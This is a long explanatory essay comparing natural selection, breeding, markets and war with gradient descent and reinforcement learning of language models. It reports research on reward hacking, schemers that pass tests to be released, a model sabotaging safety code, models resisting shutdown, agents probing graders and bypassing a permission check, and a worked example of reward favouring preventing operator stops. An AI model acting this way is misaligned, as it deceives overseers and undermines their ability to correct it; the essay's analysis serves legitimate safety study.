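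The objection matters because people often use evolution to predict how training will go wrong. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but it produced people who use contraception. Selection could change minds only through genes, which affect behaviour indirectly through development, learning and culture, and culture can change much faster than selection can respond. Gradient descent changes the network's own parameters, so an unwanted tendency is less likely to escape correction if it raises the loss during training. Direct access to the parameters doesn't help if the tendency never shows up on the training examples.

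A language model can also learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. If that counts as learning within a lifetime, training corresponds to evolution after all. Which comparison is better depends on how much a system learns after training. In the same discussion, Charlie Steiner suggested that evolution might become the better analogy for future systems that learn how to learn.

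### Selective breeding

Other writers think the closest comparison is with selective breeding, because breeders, like AI developers, decide what counts as success and control the environment. People bred dogs to behave well around people. As a result, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. On this view, one should ask whether dogs behave as their breeders wanted in the situations they were bred for, and it is misleading to ask whether they try to maximize their number of descendants.

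Breeding is slower and cruder than training, since a breeder must wait for useful variation and can only choose whole animals. Supporters of the analogy therefore expect training to be better than breeding at instilling the intended behaviour. But breeders who wanted flat faces also produced dogs that struggle to breathe, because they selected for appearance and not strongly enough for health. A companion animal's good behaviour is also weak evidence of what it would do with much greater powers.

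Breeding helps to separate two kinds of success. In selection for persistence, a thing succeeds by surviving or being copied, while in selection for score it succeeds by rating well on an outside measure, whatever else happens to it. A dog needs both, because a breeder's favourite leaves no descendants if it dies young. A network in ordinary prediction training needs only the score. Its loss for guessing the next word does not depend on whether anyone later deletes it, so the loss puts no direct pressure on it to protect itself. The network may still learn to write like someone who fears death, but it would get that tendency from the human writing it trains on.

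Developers also train several models, discard some and build on others. This is selection in the full sense, because it involves real variants and copying, but it acts on finished models and happens far less often than gradient steps.

### Competition between circuits

A single network may contain a population of circuits. A circuit is a group of parameters that together perform some part of the network's task, and several circuits may be able to do the same job. In the two-parameter network, training closes a gap of 2 between the prediction and the answer, with $a$ closing 1.6 of it and $b$ closing 0.4. If $a$ had been fixed, $b$ would have closed the whole gap, so progress in one parameter leaves less error for the other to correct.

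Competition becomes stronger when a signal passes through two parameters in succession, because the slope for each parameter is then proportional to the other's value. Such a circuit grows in proportion to its present size. Suppose two of these circuits add to the same output, all four parameters start at 0.1, and the second circuit receives an input twice as strong. Their contributions start at 0.01 and 0.02. With small enough steps, by the time the first circuit's parameters have tripled, the second's have grown ninefold, and the contributions are 0.09 and 1.62. The second circuit's share of the output has risen from 67% to 95%. If the right answer is 1.71, both circuits then stop growing.

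This case is much closer to selection than that of the single network. The circuits differ in success because of their traits, and the successful one grows, although nothing reproduces. A circuit succeeds by reducing the loss, so it doesn't grow by protecting itself in some other way. A unit that outputs zero on every training example can stay unchanged because its slopes are zero, but it doesn't grow.

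Several recent papers go further and build the competition in. *Pruning as Evolution* (2026) removes unneeded parameters by giving each group of parameters a notional population, which grows if the group's fitness is above average and shrinks if it is below. Redundant groups then decline even if they contribute something. Because the method imposes this replicator equation, it shows what such competition would do but not whether ordinary training contains it. *Evolution-Inspired Sample Competition for Deep Neural Network Optimization* (2026) claims that standard training neglects competition between individuals, and adds competition between training examples. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) also treats training examples as the competitors, with successful strategies spreading among them. It concludes that gradient descent is badly suited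 to learning core features, as opposed to shortcuts such as recognizing a cow by the grass behind it.

Studies of small networks provide more direct evidence. In *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency* (2023), Vikrant Varma and co-authors examined networks that first memorize answers to arithmetic problems and much later begin to solve new ones. They proposed that a memorizing circuit develops quickly, but a general one produces equally confident answers with smaller parameters. The general circuit eventually takes over because training includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks all parameters. Memorizing more examples requires larger parameters, so they predicted that memorizing would have the advantage on a small enough data set. When they continued training a successful network on fewer examples, it went back to memorizing.

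Aaditya Singh and co-authors studied small networks similar to language models in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025). The networks learned to work out labels from examples in the prompt, then gradually lost this ability as a strategy that relied partly on stored knowledge replaced it. The two strategies competed, but they also shared parts of their circuits, and the first could not emerge quickly without the slow development of the second. Unlike two wasps or two firms, circuits that share parameters are not separate variants, so a gradient step that strengthens one may also strengthen the other.

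## Reinforcement learning of language models

Reinforcement learning acts on a language model's answers, which are easier to count as separate variants than circuits that share parameters. The model writes several answers to the same question, a grader gives each a score, called the reward, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The grader may be a program that checks a sum or runs tests on code, or a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer. Developers usually apply this training to a base model, which has already learned to predict text.

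Reinforcement learning looks much more like selection than prediction training does. Answers vary because the model picks each token partly at random. They earn different rewards depending on their content, and training leaves the model more likely to produce the successful ones. Training changes each answer's share of the model's later output without copying any answer directly, and the replicator equation describes changes in shares.

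### From rewards to shares

Suppose a model has to say whether the result of a long multiplication is correct. In 90% of its answers it guesses, and is right half the time. In 9% it makes a rough estimate, and is right 60% of the time. In the remaining 1% it works through the whole calculation and is always right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average rewards for the three methods are 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0, and the average over all answers is 0.514.

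Let $x_i$ be the share of answers that use method $i$, $r_i$ that method's average reward, and $\bar r$ the overall average. Language models turn internal scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax. In a simplified model with one score $y_i$ for each method,

$$x_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}.$$

Training changes the scores, and a small change in the scores changes the shares by

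$$\Delta x_i = x_i\Bigl(\Delta y_i - \sum_j x_j\,\Delta y_j\Bigr).$$

The sum is the average change in score, so a method gains share only if its score rises by more than the average. Now suppose that training changes each score by $\eta(r_i-\bar r)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The average change is then zero, because rewards above and below the mean cancel, and

$$\Delta x_i = \eta\,x_i\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

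This is the replicator equation with reward as fitness. The earlier version also divided by average fitness, which affects only the speed.

An algorithm called the natural policy gradient changes the scores in exactly this way. It measures the size of a step by how much the model's output probabilities change, whereas the ordinary policy gradient measures it by how much the parameters change. The ordinary gradient follows the slope of average reward with respect to each score, which is $x_i(r_i-\bar r)$. The extra factor $x_i$ means that a rare method's score moves slowly. Its share then responds slowly as well, so rarity counts twice. With a learning rate of 1, the two rules predict these first steps:

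| Method | Share | Average reward | Change under the replicator rule | Change under the ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.90 | 0.5 | −0.0126 | −0.0018 |
| Estimate | 0.09 | 0.6 | +0.0077 | +0.0017 |
| Calculate | 0.01 | 1.0 | +0.0049 | +0.00015 |

Estimating gains more than calculating at first under both rules, because the model already does it nine times as often. If training continues in small steps, estimating never exceeds about 13% of answers under the replicator rule. Under the ordinary gradient, it rises to about two thirds before calculating overtakes it, and calculating takes roughly twelve times as long to reach half of all answers as it does under the replicator rule. A developer who used the ordinary gradient and stopped training too early would get a model that mostly estimates.

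*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) showed that the extra factor does more damage when rewards change. The learner played a coin-matching game against an opponent that chose heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the switch, a learner trained with the ordinary gradient chose tails so rarely that it adapted slowly, and adding a third option that always lost made it adapt much more slowly still. Removing the factor from the update gave a method that adapted quickly and did better in simplified versions of poker.

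Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved that, for a fixed set of behaviours, the ordinary gradient eventually eliminates every behaviour that earns less than the best, as the replicator equation does. The two rules differ, however, when two behaviours tie for the highest reward. The replicator equation keeps their ratio constant, while the ordinary gradient increases the lead of whichever was more common at the start.

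In real training, the averages come from small samples. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's score with the group's average. If a method is used in 1% of answers, it appears in only about 8% of groups of eight, and training can't reinforce it in the others. If all eight answers fail, every score equals the average and no answer becomes more likely. Similarly, competition among retail chains can't favour flexible pricing until some chain tries it.

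Real models also depart from the replicator equation because all their answers come from the same parameters, and this helps rare behaviour. A model that learns to calculate on easy questions may start to calculate on hard ones, even if it had never done so there.

### Whether training adds anything new

If training can reinforce only what a model already does, it should make existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) by giving models many attempts at each problem. The trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models solved more when each had hundreds. The base models could already produce the reasoning in the trained models' answers.

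Selection can produce this pattern by narrowing what a model does. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts, and after training it solves one in 95% of attempts and never solves the other. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 10% to about 48%. With a hundred attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both and the trained model only one.

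*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training, when it always chose the likeliest next token, and got right afterwards. With random sampling, the untrained model solved these problems in 23.5% of single attempts, and it solved each one at least once in 64 attempts. With that many attempts, a model can sometimes reach the right number through bad reasoning, so the second result may overstate what it could already do. The paper also finds that much of the gain from short training came from putting answers in the required format, while 2,000 further steps modestly improved reasoning.

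Some of the accuracy that language models gain from reinforcement learning comes from finishing their answers within a length limit. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 publicly released models with the models they started from, using eight answers to each physics or mathematics problem. Yang divided the change in accuracy into three parts: finishing before the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had finished but got wrong all eight times. The third part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any set of problems, after subtracting problems that only the starting model solved. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang resampled or read the answers. But all 20 models had started from models that could already reason at length, so there may have been little left for training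 to add.

Experiments that control what a model knows beforehand find more evidence that reinforcement learning can teach new abilities. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses artificial problems with known steps. It finds real gains, even when models are allowed 128 attempts, if earlier training left room for improvement and the new problems were difficult but not out of reach. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies Countdown, a game where players use arithmetic on given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to handle more numbers than they had seen in training and to combine steps in new arrangements.

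A small calculation helps to reconcile these findings. If a problem takes eight steps and a model gets each step right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 15,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model solves the whole problem in about two thirds of attempts. Training has only amplified steps the model could already do, but the result is a complete solution that the base model would almost never have produced. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends this account of how new abilities arise.

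A strategy can also spread without being better on every problem. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports experiments in which models that could reason in two ways learned to use whichever worked better on each problem. One way became more common because it worked better on more of the training problems.

Unlike culling, reinforcement learning can produce something better than the best variant already present. Each round of training changes the model that writes the next round of answers, so small improvements can accumulate. But the improvements must start from something the model does often enough for the grader to reward.

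### Selection among whole models

Evolution strategies avoid this limit by varying the model itself. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) made 30 copies of a model in each round, with small random changes to all the parameters, and tested them. They then changed the original by the average of those random changes, weighted by how well each copy did. The population consists of models instead of the answers used in ordinary reinforcement learning.

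Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and the older PPO, on Countdown. Across seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 18 for PPO and 21 for GRPO. The smallest model started at 0.1% accuracy. Reinforcement learning raised this to at most 0.5%, because the model produced almost no correct answers to reinforce, while evolution strategies raised it to 14.4%.

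Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same implementation of evolution strategies but found that GRPO did better in seven of eight comparisons. Two of the models appear in both studies:

| Model | Study | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
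| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

GRPO scored more than twice as high on both models in the later study as in the earlier one. The earlier advantage of evolution strategies may therefore have come more from how each team set up GRPO than from any general strength of selection among models. That difference in setup does not explain the result for the smallest model, which Abdi and colleagues did not test.

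The methods differed more clearly in their side effects. As the Qwen model continued training on Countdown with evolution strategies, its performance on an unrelated test of everyday reasoning fell by about 10%, and it kept falling after Countdown scores had stopped rising. With GRPO, performance on that test stayed stable. Evolution strategies moved the parameters about a thousand times as far as GRPO, which left around 95% of them practically unchanged. In a space with a billion dimensions, random mutations mostly move the parameters in directions that don't improve the Countdown score, and so does an average of 30 mutations. These movements can leave the score unchanged while damaging abilities it doesn't measure.

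Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for giving answers of the right length. When they trained it using GRPO, with a weak penalty or none for departing from the original model, it sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Models trained with evolution strategies earned similar rewards without doing this. Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies favour parameter settings whose neighbours also score well, and that settings that produce meaningless strings rarely have such neighbours. This explanation resembles the "survival of the flattest" in populations with high mutation rates, but it is still a hypothesis.

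An optimizing model that contains only the reward would predict the same behaviour from both methods. It would get the scores roughly right, but it couldn't predict the forgetting or the meaningless symbols.

### Motives that earn the same reward

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, describes selection inside a model. The variants are "cognitive patterns", which are any computations in the model that influence its behaviour, including motives. A pattern gains influence when training reinforces the behaviour it causes. To predict a trained model's motives, one therefore asks which motives would have led to the most reinforced behaviour.

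The difficulty is that very different motives pass this test. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, describes three:

- A fitness-seeker pursues reward, or influence over the deployed model, for its own sake.
- A schemer has some other long-term goal and earns reward because a model that does well in training will later have power to pursue that goal.
- A kludge is a bundle of habits that happen to earn reward, such as flattering users or writing code that passes only the listed tests.

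When several motives lead to the best-rewarded behaviour in training, selection doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose that honest problem-solving governs 80% of a model's answers and earns an average reward of 0.8, because some tests are faulty. Habits govern 14%, reward-seeking 5% and scheming 1%, and all of these earn 1 by exploiting the faults. Under the replicator equation, honest problem-solving disappears and the others keep their relative proportions, ending at 70%, 25% and 5%. Under the ordinary gradient, habits would do even better, because they were more common initially. The reward therefore determines how the model behaves in training, but its motives depend on those it had before.

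A model's motives matter when it faces a situation that training did not cover. A schemer might disable its oversight, while a model driven by a bundle of habits would be unlikely to carry out a plan so unlike its training. The follow-up post also notes that the selection model leaves out reflection, which might change a model's motives more than training does, and any culture that AI systems develop by communicating with each other.

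Barzdukas and colleagues built a simple version of this problem by training a small language model on 1,500 transcripts of two invented characters. Alice correctly answers multiple-choice questions marked A and refuses to answer those marked B, and Bob does the opposite. The questions are otherwise identical. After this training, the model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to A questions, without using any B questions. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions.

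Nobody had rewarded the model for refusing B questions. Refusal spread because it belonged to the same character as the rewarded answers, much as a harmful gene can spread when it sits next to a useful one on a chromosome. The same effect appeared with twenty characters, each of which answered three of six types of question. In another version, characters refused questions dated after a certain year. Training on questions from 2025 and then 2026 ended the refusals for each year in turn, but accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero. Because the researchers deliberately put the characters into the models, these experiments show that selection can have such effects, but not how often it does in ordinary models.

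### Whether reward becomes the goal

In 2022, the AI researcher Alexander Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that people too readily assume a trained system will want reward. He defined a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. For example, an agent rewarded for eating pizza would be a reward optimizer only if it reliably preferred the reward alone to the pizza alone. Most agents that earn a lot of reward need not have this preference.

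He bases this on how policy-gradient training works. In the update rule, reward is a number that determines how strongly the parameters change, and the model need not perceive or represent it. If the model never tries to seize control of the reward, training never reinforces such attempts. Reward thus shapes the model's habits just as the number of surviving offspring shapes an animal that has no concept of offspring.

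This argument shows that reward need not become the goal, but it doesn't rule out that it will. A language model's training data includes descriptions of how developers train language models, so the model may well form a representation of its grader, and reasoning about what the grader will accept could earn more reward than ignoring it. Critics also point out that simple training can produce a system that plans. The network may represent the future even though the update rule doesn't need to. Turner's argument and the behavioural selection model are more compatible on this point than they first seem, because both treat reward as a cause of motives and leave open which motives it causes.

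Even obvious cheating doesn't establish that a model is seeking reward. A model that writes code to pass the listed tests without solving the problem may be seeking reward, or it may only have learned that such code is appropriate in that situation. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test, apparently mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. An interest in the scorer is easier to explain if a model represents how graders judge it, but the interest could be a habit that helped with earlier tasks.

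Researchers can learn more about a model's motives by changing whether its instructions allow cheating while keeping the reward for cheating the same. Monte MacDiarmid and co-authors at Anthropic did this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways that training had not rewarded. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. When the training instructions said cheating was acceptable, the model cheated just as much, in over 99% of cases, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

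The rewarded behaviour was nearly the same in both conditions, so selection for reward can't explain the difference by itself. More plausibly, the model had learned from human writing that people who break one rule tend to break others, and permission removed that association. This fits the claim that earlier training determines which motive the model learns when the reward doesn't.

Mia Taylor and co-authors found a related effect in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025). They trained GPT-4.1 to imitate harmless examples of gaming a grader, such as stuffing a text with the words the grader was looking for. The resulting model sometimes tried to avoid being shut down, although none of the examples had taught it to. The model was trained by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but the result shows that a model can acquire self-protective behaviour without any selection for it. Someone who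 saw only the finished model might wrongly attribute the behaviour to instrumental reasoning or selection.

### Coherent preferences

An agent can maximize something only if its choices are consistent. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested this consistency in language models by asking them to choose between many pairs of outcomes. A single scale of value explained the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models showed circular preferences, like those of Omohundro's traveller, less than 1% of the time. In more open questions, they picked the outcome they seemed to value most in over 60% of cases. Larger models were also less willing to accept changes to their values, a tendency Bostrom predicted.

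These tests required a choice, so they could make indifference look like a preference. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that the values language models express can change a great deal when researchers present the question slightly differently. If the preferences depend on the wording, a single scale may fit the answers to one questionnaire but predict little else.

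Selection for reward also may not make preferences consistent. Omohundro argued that circular preferences disappear because competitors exploit them. Training on mathematics and programming doesn't usually offer a model the sequence of trades that would expose circular preferences, so there is little pressure to remove them. The consistency that Mazeika and co-authors found may come from imitating people whose stated preferences are fairly consistent.

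Alexander Hägele and co-authors looked at actions as well as stated preferences in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They gave models the same task many times and divided the models' errors into bias, the part that stays the same across attempts, and variance, the part that changes. They defined incoherence as the share of the error due to variance. If the right answer is 10 and a model always answers 12, its error is entirely bias. If it answers 8 and 12 equally often, its average is right and its error is entirely variance.

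Hägele and co-authors found that models' errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or acted. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were often only as coherent, or less so. The researchers concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Incoherence in this sense can increase while a model gets better at its task. Suppose squared bias falls from 9 to 1 and variance from 1 to 0.5. Total error drops from 10 to 1.5, but variance's share of it rises from 10% to 33%. A chess player who always wants to win but blunders at random would also count as incoherent. So the results are good evidence against assuming that errors on long tasks come from one stable wrong goal, but weaker evidence that the models have no stable goals.

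### What trained models come close to maximizing

An optimizing model of a trained language model works best when the quantity being maximized is average reward on the training tasks. For example, Yang found that reinforcement learning moved the length of answers towards whatever earned the most reward under the token limit in training. With a short limit, models whose answers had often run over learned to finish in time. With a long limit, some models learned to write more, and then ran out of tokens more often than before reinforcement learning. Maximizing reward under the limit predicts changes in both directions.

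The same rule predicts that a model will cheat if the grader allows it and the model tries it. It predicts less well how close a model will come to the optimum. Yue and colleagues found that six popular training methods performed similarly and all remained far from using everything the base model could do. The worked example suggests one reason, which is that training with the ordinary gradient can stay on the second-best method for a long time. This result is closer to Alchian's view than to Friedman's, because training reliably favours methods that do better than average but may not reach the best one.

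The optimizing model is therefore approximately true of average reward, for tasks like those in training and among behaviours that the language model tries. It is much less reliable for new kinds of task, as the refusals of B questions show. It also does not justify replacing reward with another quantity, such as survival or resources.

Reward can favour self-protection in some tasks. Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for each long task it completes, and completes 80% of them if left alone. If an operator stops one run in ten, and stopped runs earn nothing, its average reward is 0.72. A variant that prevents the operator from stopping it would average 0.8, so training would reinforce that behaviour if the model ever tried it and the grader didn't penalize it. If the developers leave stopped runs out of the training data, the advantage disappears.

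## What the cases share and where they differ

In all six processes, an optimizing model tends to fit best where a situation arises often and mistakes have serious consequences. But the processes differ in what counts as success, how accurately they preserve what succeeds, and how many rounds of selection they run.

| Process | What varies | What carries over, and how faithfully | What counts as success | Strength and speed | Fit of the optimizing model |
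|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection of organisms | Genes | Genes, almost exactly, though mating breaks up combinations | More descendants than rivals leave | Depends on the situation; up to millions of generations | Close for some traits, such as the bias of fig wasps towards daughters |
| Competition between firms | Routines and owners' policies | Surviving firms keep their routines, and rivals copy them roughly | Solvency, and more retained profit than competitors | About 8% of American firms close each year; changes can take decades | Good for the direction of change, uneven for the exact optimum |
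| Competition between traders | Beliefs and saving rules | Traders keep their rules while wealth moves between them | Fastest growth of wealth share | Depends on the size of errors and how often bets pay out; months to centuries | Close in theory if markets are complete and traders equally patient; uncertain in real markets |
| War between states | Institutions and policies | Conquerors impose them and governments imitate them, both loosely | Survival, security or influence, depending on the theorist | Under 1% of states died each year from 1816 to 2000 | Unclear, because theorists disagree about the quantity |
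| Gradient descent | Parameters, through calculated changes | The network keeps everything except the latest change | Low error on the training examples | Often hundreds of thousands of steps; responds to very slight slopes | Close for common kinds of training example |
| Reinforcement learning | A model's answers | Training makes an answer more likely without copying it | Above-average reward | Usually hundreds or thousands of steps, over days or weeks | Good for average reward on familiar tasks, poor for new kinds of task |

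### What success brings

How each optimizer treats survival depends on which quantity in the table it maximizes. A fig wasp mother gives up her life to reach a place where she can lay eggs. A profit-maximizing firm may pay out the reserves that would have kept it alive, and a state that seeks influence may risk its existence in a war. Saying only that they all "seek survival and resources" omits how much of one each will give up for the other.

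Unlike neural networks, organisms, firms, traders and states can use what they gain in one round of selection to help them in the next. Offspring can breed, retained profit buys machinery, winnings pay for larger bets, and conquered land supplies soldiers. Selection of this kind often favours gathering resources because resources accumulate. A network that predicts one batch of text well starts the next with improved parameters but no additional computers.

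### Copying errors and numbers of rounds

The enzyme that copies DNA makes about one mistake per 100,000 letters. According to *The Selfish Machine*, proofreading and repair reduce the final rate in animals and plants to one in ten billion or less. A gene of 1,000 letters then changes in at most one copy in ten million. If a rival firm or army copies a routine with 100 parts and gets each part right 99% of the time, only 37% of the copies will be complete. A routine that works only when complete would then need to produce 2.7 times as many copies as a perfectly copied alternative to keep its share. Firms partly avoid this problem because a surviving firm can keep its own routine without copying it.

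The number of rounds of selection varies just as widely, from millions of generations of fig wasps to the four wars between European great powers in the century before 1914.

Computers can copy a trained network almost perfectly, including everything it has learned, whereas a wasp's eggs contain nothing that she learned. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models this inheritance of acquired improvements separately, to see how it changes the speed of adaptation. But successive AI products are harder to compare with generations. *The Selfish Machine* points out that developers borrow from several earlier systems at once and sometimes redesign large parts from scratch, so it can be hard to tell which system descends from which.

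More rounds and better copying can bring a process closer to its optimum, but they don't determine what the optimum is. A process that selects for low error may not produce any tendency to survive, even after a million accurate steps.

### Lasting and scoring well

Organisms, firms and states undergo selection for persistence, where success consists in surviving or being copied. In a simple case, an organism's fitness is

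$$w = s\,b,$$

where $s$ is its chance of surviving to breed and $b$ is the number of offspring it has if it does. Raising $s$ by a tenth raises fitness by a tenth, whatever else the organism does. Suppose one type survives 80% of the time and then has 5 offspring, for an average of 4. A more cautious type that survives 88% of the time and has 4.6 offspring averages slightly more, about 4.05. It will spread although it is worse at breeding.

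Training selects networks by their score on the training tasks. Suppose one version of a network scores 5 and has an 80% chance of surviving an attempt to delete it, while another scores 4.6 and has an 88% chance. Training will favour the first, because the chance of surviving deletion is not part of the score.

For self-preservation, this difference matters more than speed or copying fidelity. Under selection for persistence, anything that improves survival has an advantage unless its drawbacks outweigh that benefit, so self-protection can develop in many situations without foresight. *Instrumental succession* draws a similar contrast between organisms, whose intermediate goals natural selection shaped to serve reproduction, and AI systems, which people engineer. Under selection for score, self-protection has to come from something else, such as a task where interruptions reduce reward,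 training on human writing, or the model's own reasoning that survival would serve its goals. Training scores can't directly favour resistance to deletion after training, because the deletion happens after the last score.

Even selection for persistence need not make every individual protect itself. A language model can have thousands of runs going at once, and stopping one leaves the model intact. If selection favoured models that last, it would favour whatever led people to keep and copy them, which might have little to do with how a single run responds to being stopped.

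### Three borderline examples

Score and persistence are harder to tell apart after training, because developers do more with models than train them. One way to distinguish them is to imagine two models with the same score, one better at staying in use, and ask whether that one will have more influence on later models.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying customers within days because users protested. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. GPT-4o stayed in use for those few months because people enjoyed talking to it, which is different from resisting shutdown. But a model that encouraged users to depend on it could also be kept in use longer.

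Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model mathematically when such human choices favour AI systems that benefit people. Benefits to humanity in general don't help the systems that provide them, because rival systems share in the results. Helpful systems gain an advantage only if people specifically support them, for instance by restoring them after a failure.

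In a simplified version of the model, the copies of an AI system either help humans or spend all their resources on making more copies. In a normal period, the self-serving copies double in number and the helpful ones stay the same. In one period out of five, at random, all copies fail and humans restore only the helpful ones. A system with no helpful copies dies out at the first failure, while one with only helpful copies never grows. Long-run growth is highest, at about 21% per period, when 40% of the copies are helpful. The system does best by giving up some growth in normal periods to avoid ruin, like the bettor who follows the Kelly rule.

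The best share of helpful copies falls to zero if humans mistakenly restore half of the self-serving copies as well, or if the system becomes good enough at restoring itself. Lo and Zhao also find that people may stop trying to tell helpful systems from others, since those who don't try still share the benefits. Lo and Zhao derive these results from assumptions about growth and failure, not from measurements of how people treat actual AI systems, so the results only identify conditions to look for.

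Developers test several checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved during training, and release one. They may run that checkpoint on thousands of machines, so a high score leads to copying. But choosing the best of twenty checkpoints is only one round of selection, so it can't build a complicated new trait.

Selection can favour models that want to be selected. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers tests in which developers truthfully offer a model high reward for harmful behaviour. A model that wants only reward will accept and reveal itself. One that wants influence after release will refuse, because accepting would make developers less likely to release it. Suppose that 90% of candidate models have the intended motives, 9% seek reward and 1% seek influence for some hidden purpose. If testing removes nine tenths of the reward-seekers but only a tenth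 of the influence-seekers, the two kinds become equally common. Influence-seekers still make up about 1% of the remaining models, so the test has reduced the total danger, but they account for a larger part of the danger that remains.

*Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of a failed release, shows that simpler traits can also pass through a weakness in the selection process, even if the model has no desire to be released. In April 2025 the company released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. The model had done well in standard tests and a small user trial, although some expert testers thought its behaviour seemed slightly off. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

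When a model's outputs train its successor, traits can pass to the new model even if developers delete the old one. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and co-authors gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal, although the lists never mentioned owls. The effect disappeared when the two models started from different networks.

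This is inheritance, but selection also requires that the trait affect which outputs developers use, and a liking for owls doesn't improve a list of numbers. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) gives an example of a trait that does affect selection. Two coding agents find a way around a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record. The other saves it as a reusable skill, scores well with it and later uses it again, and a model trained on its work may learn the same shortcut. The shortcut can then persist whether or not the original agent survives. A tendency to resist shutdown could spread in the same way if it improved the work that developers selected for training.

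*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* covers the further case in which AI systems design their successors and humans decide how much computing power each line receives. A line's long-run success then depends on both its systems' own performance and how good they are at designing successful descendants. Performance is not guaranteed to improve in general, but it approaches the best reachable level if it has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of descendants identical to itself.

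If human judgement decides which systems get computing power, deception can spread too. A system with an ability of 7 that gains 2 points by fooling its evaluators will receive more computing power than an honest system with an ability of 8. The paper suggests using objective tests instead, but those can also have faults. For example, some models exploit faulty programming tests.

### Hendrycks on competition between AI systems

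Competition after training might reward survival even if training itself doesn't. The AI researcher Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that Lewontin's conditions will hold for AI systems. Companies and armies will use many different systems, new systems will resemble old ones because developers reuse code, data and designs, and some designs will spread more than others. He also argues that competition will push organizations to give AI systems more decisions and fewer restrictions, because organizations that refuse will fall behind.

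Hendrycks then argues that this kind of selection tends to favour "selfish" systems, meaning systems whose behaviour spreads their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend it. For example, an AI system that is easy to turn off is less likely to remain in use than one built so deeply into daily operations that turning it off is disruptive. Hendrycks expects power-seeking to spread for similar reasons, and to spread quickly, because many generations of AI could pass within one human generation.

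He contrasts this "fitness convergence" with instrumental convergence. In his view, a machine built only to make paperclips would do poorly against rivals with broader goals, so competition limits how far a system can pursue a single goal. He also accepts that selection can favour giving up power or sacrificing an individual to save its relatives. He therefore goes too far in claiming that an AI is by definition less likely to propagate if it doesn't preserve itself, and the fig wasp mother is a counterexample.

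The intensity of selection determines whether it can overcome chance, imitation and deliberate design, though Hendrycks writes that intensity is the only question left once the basic conditions hold. Lewontin's conditions don't specify how intense selection is.

### Domesticated or feral

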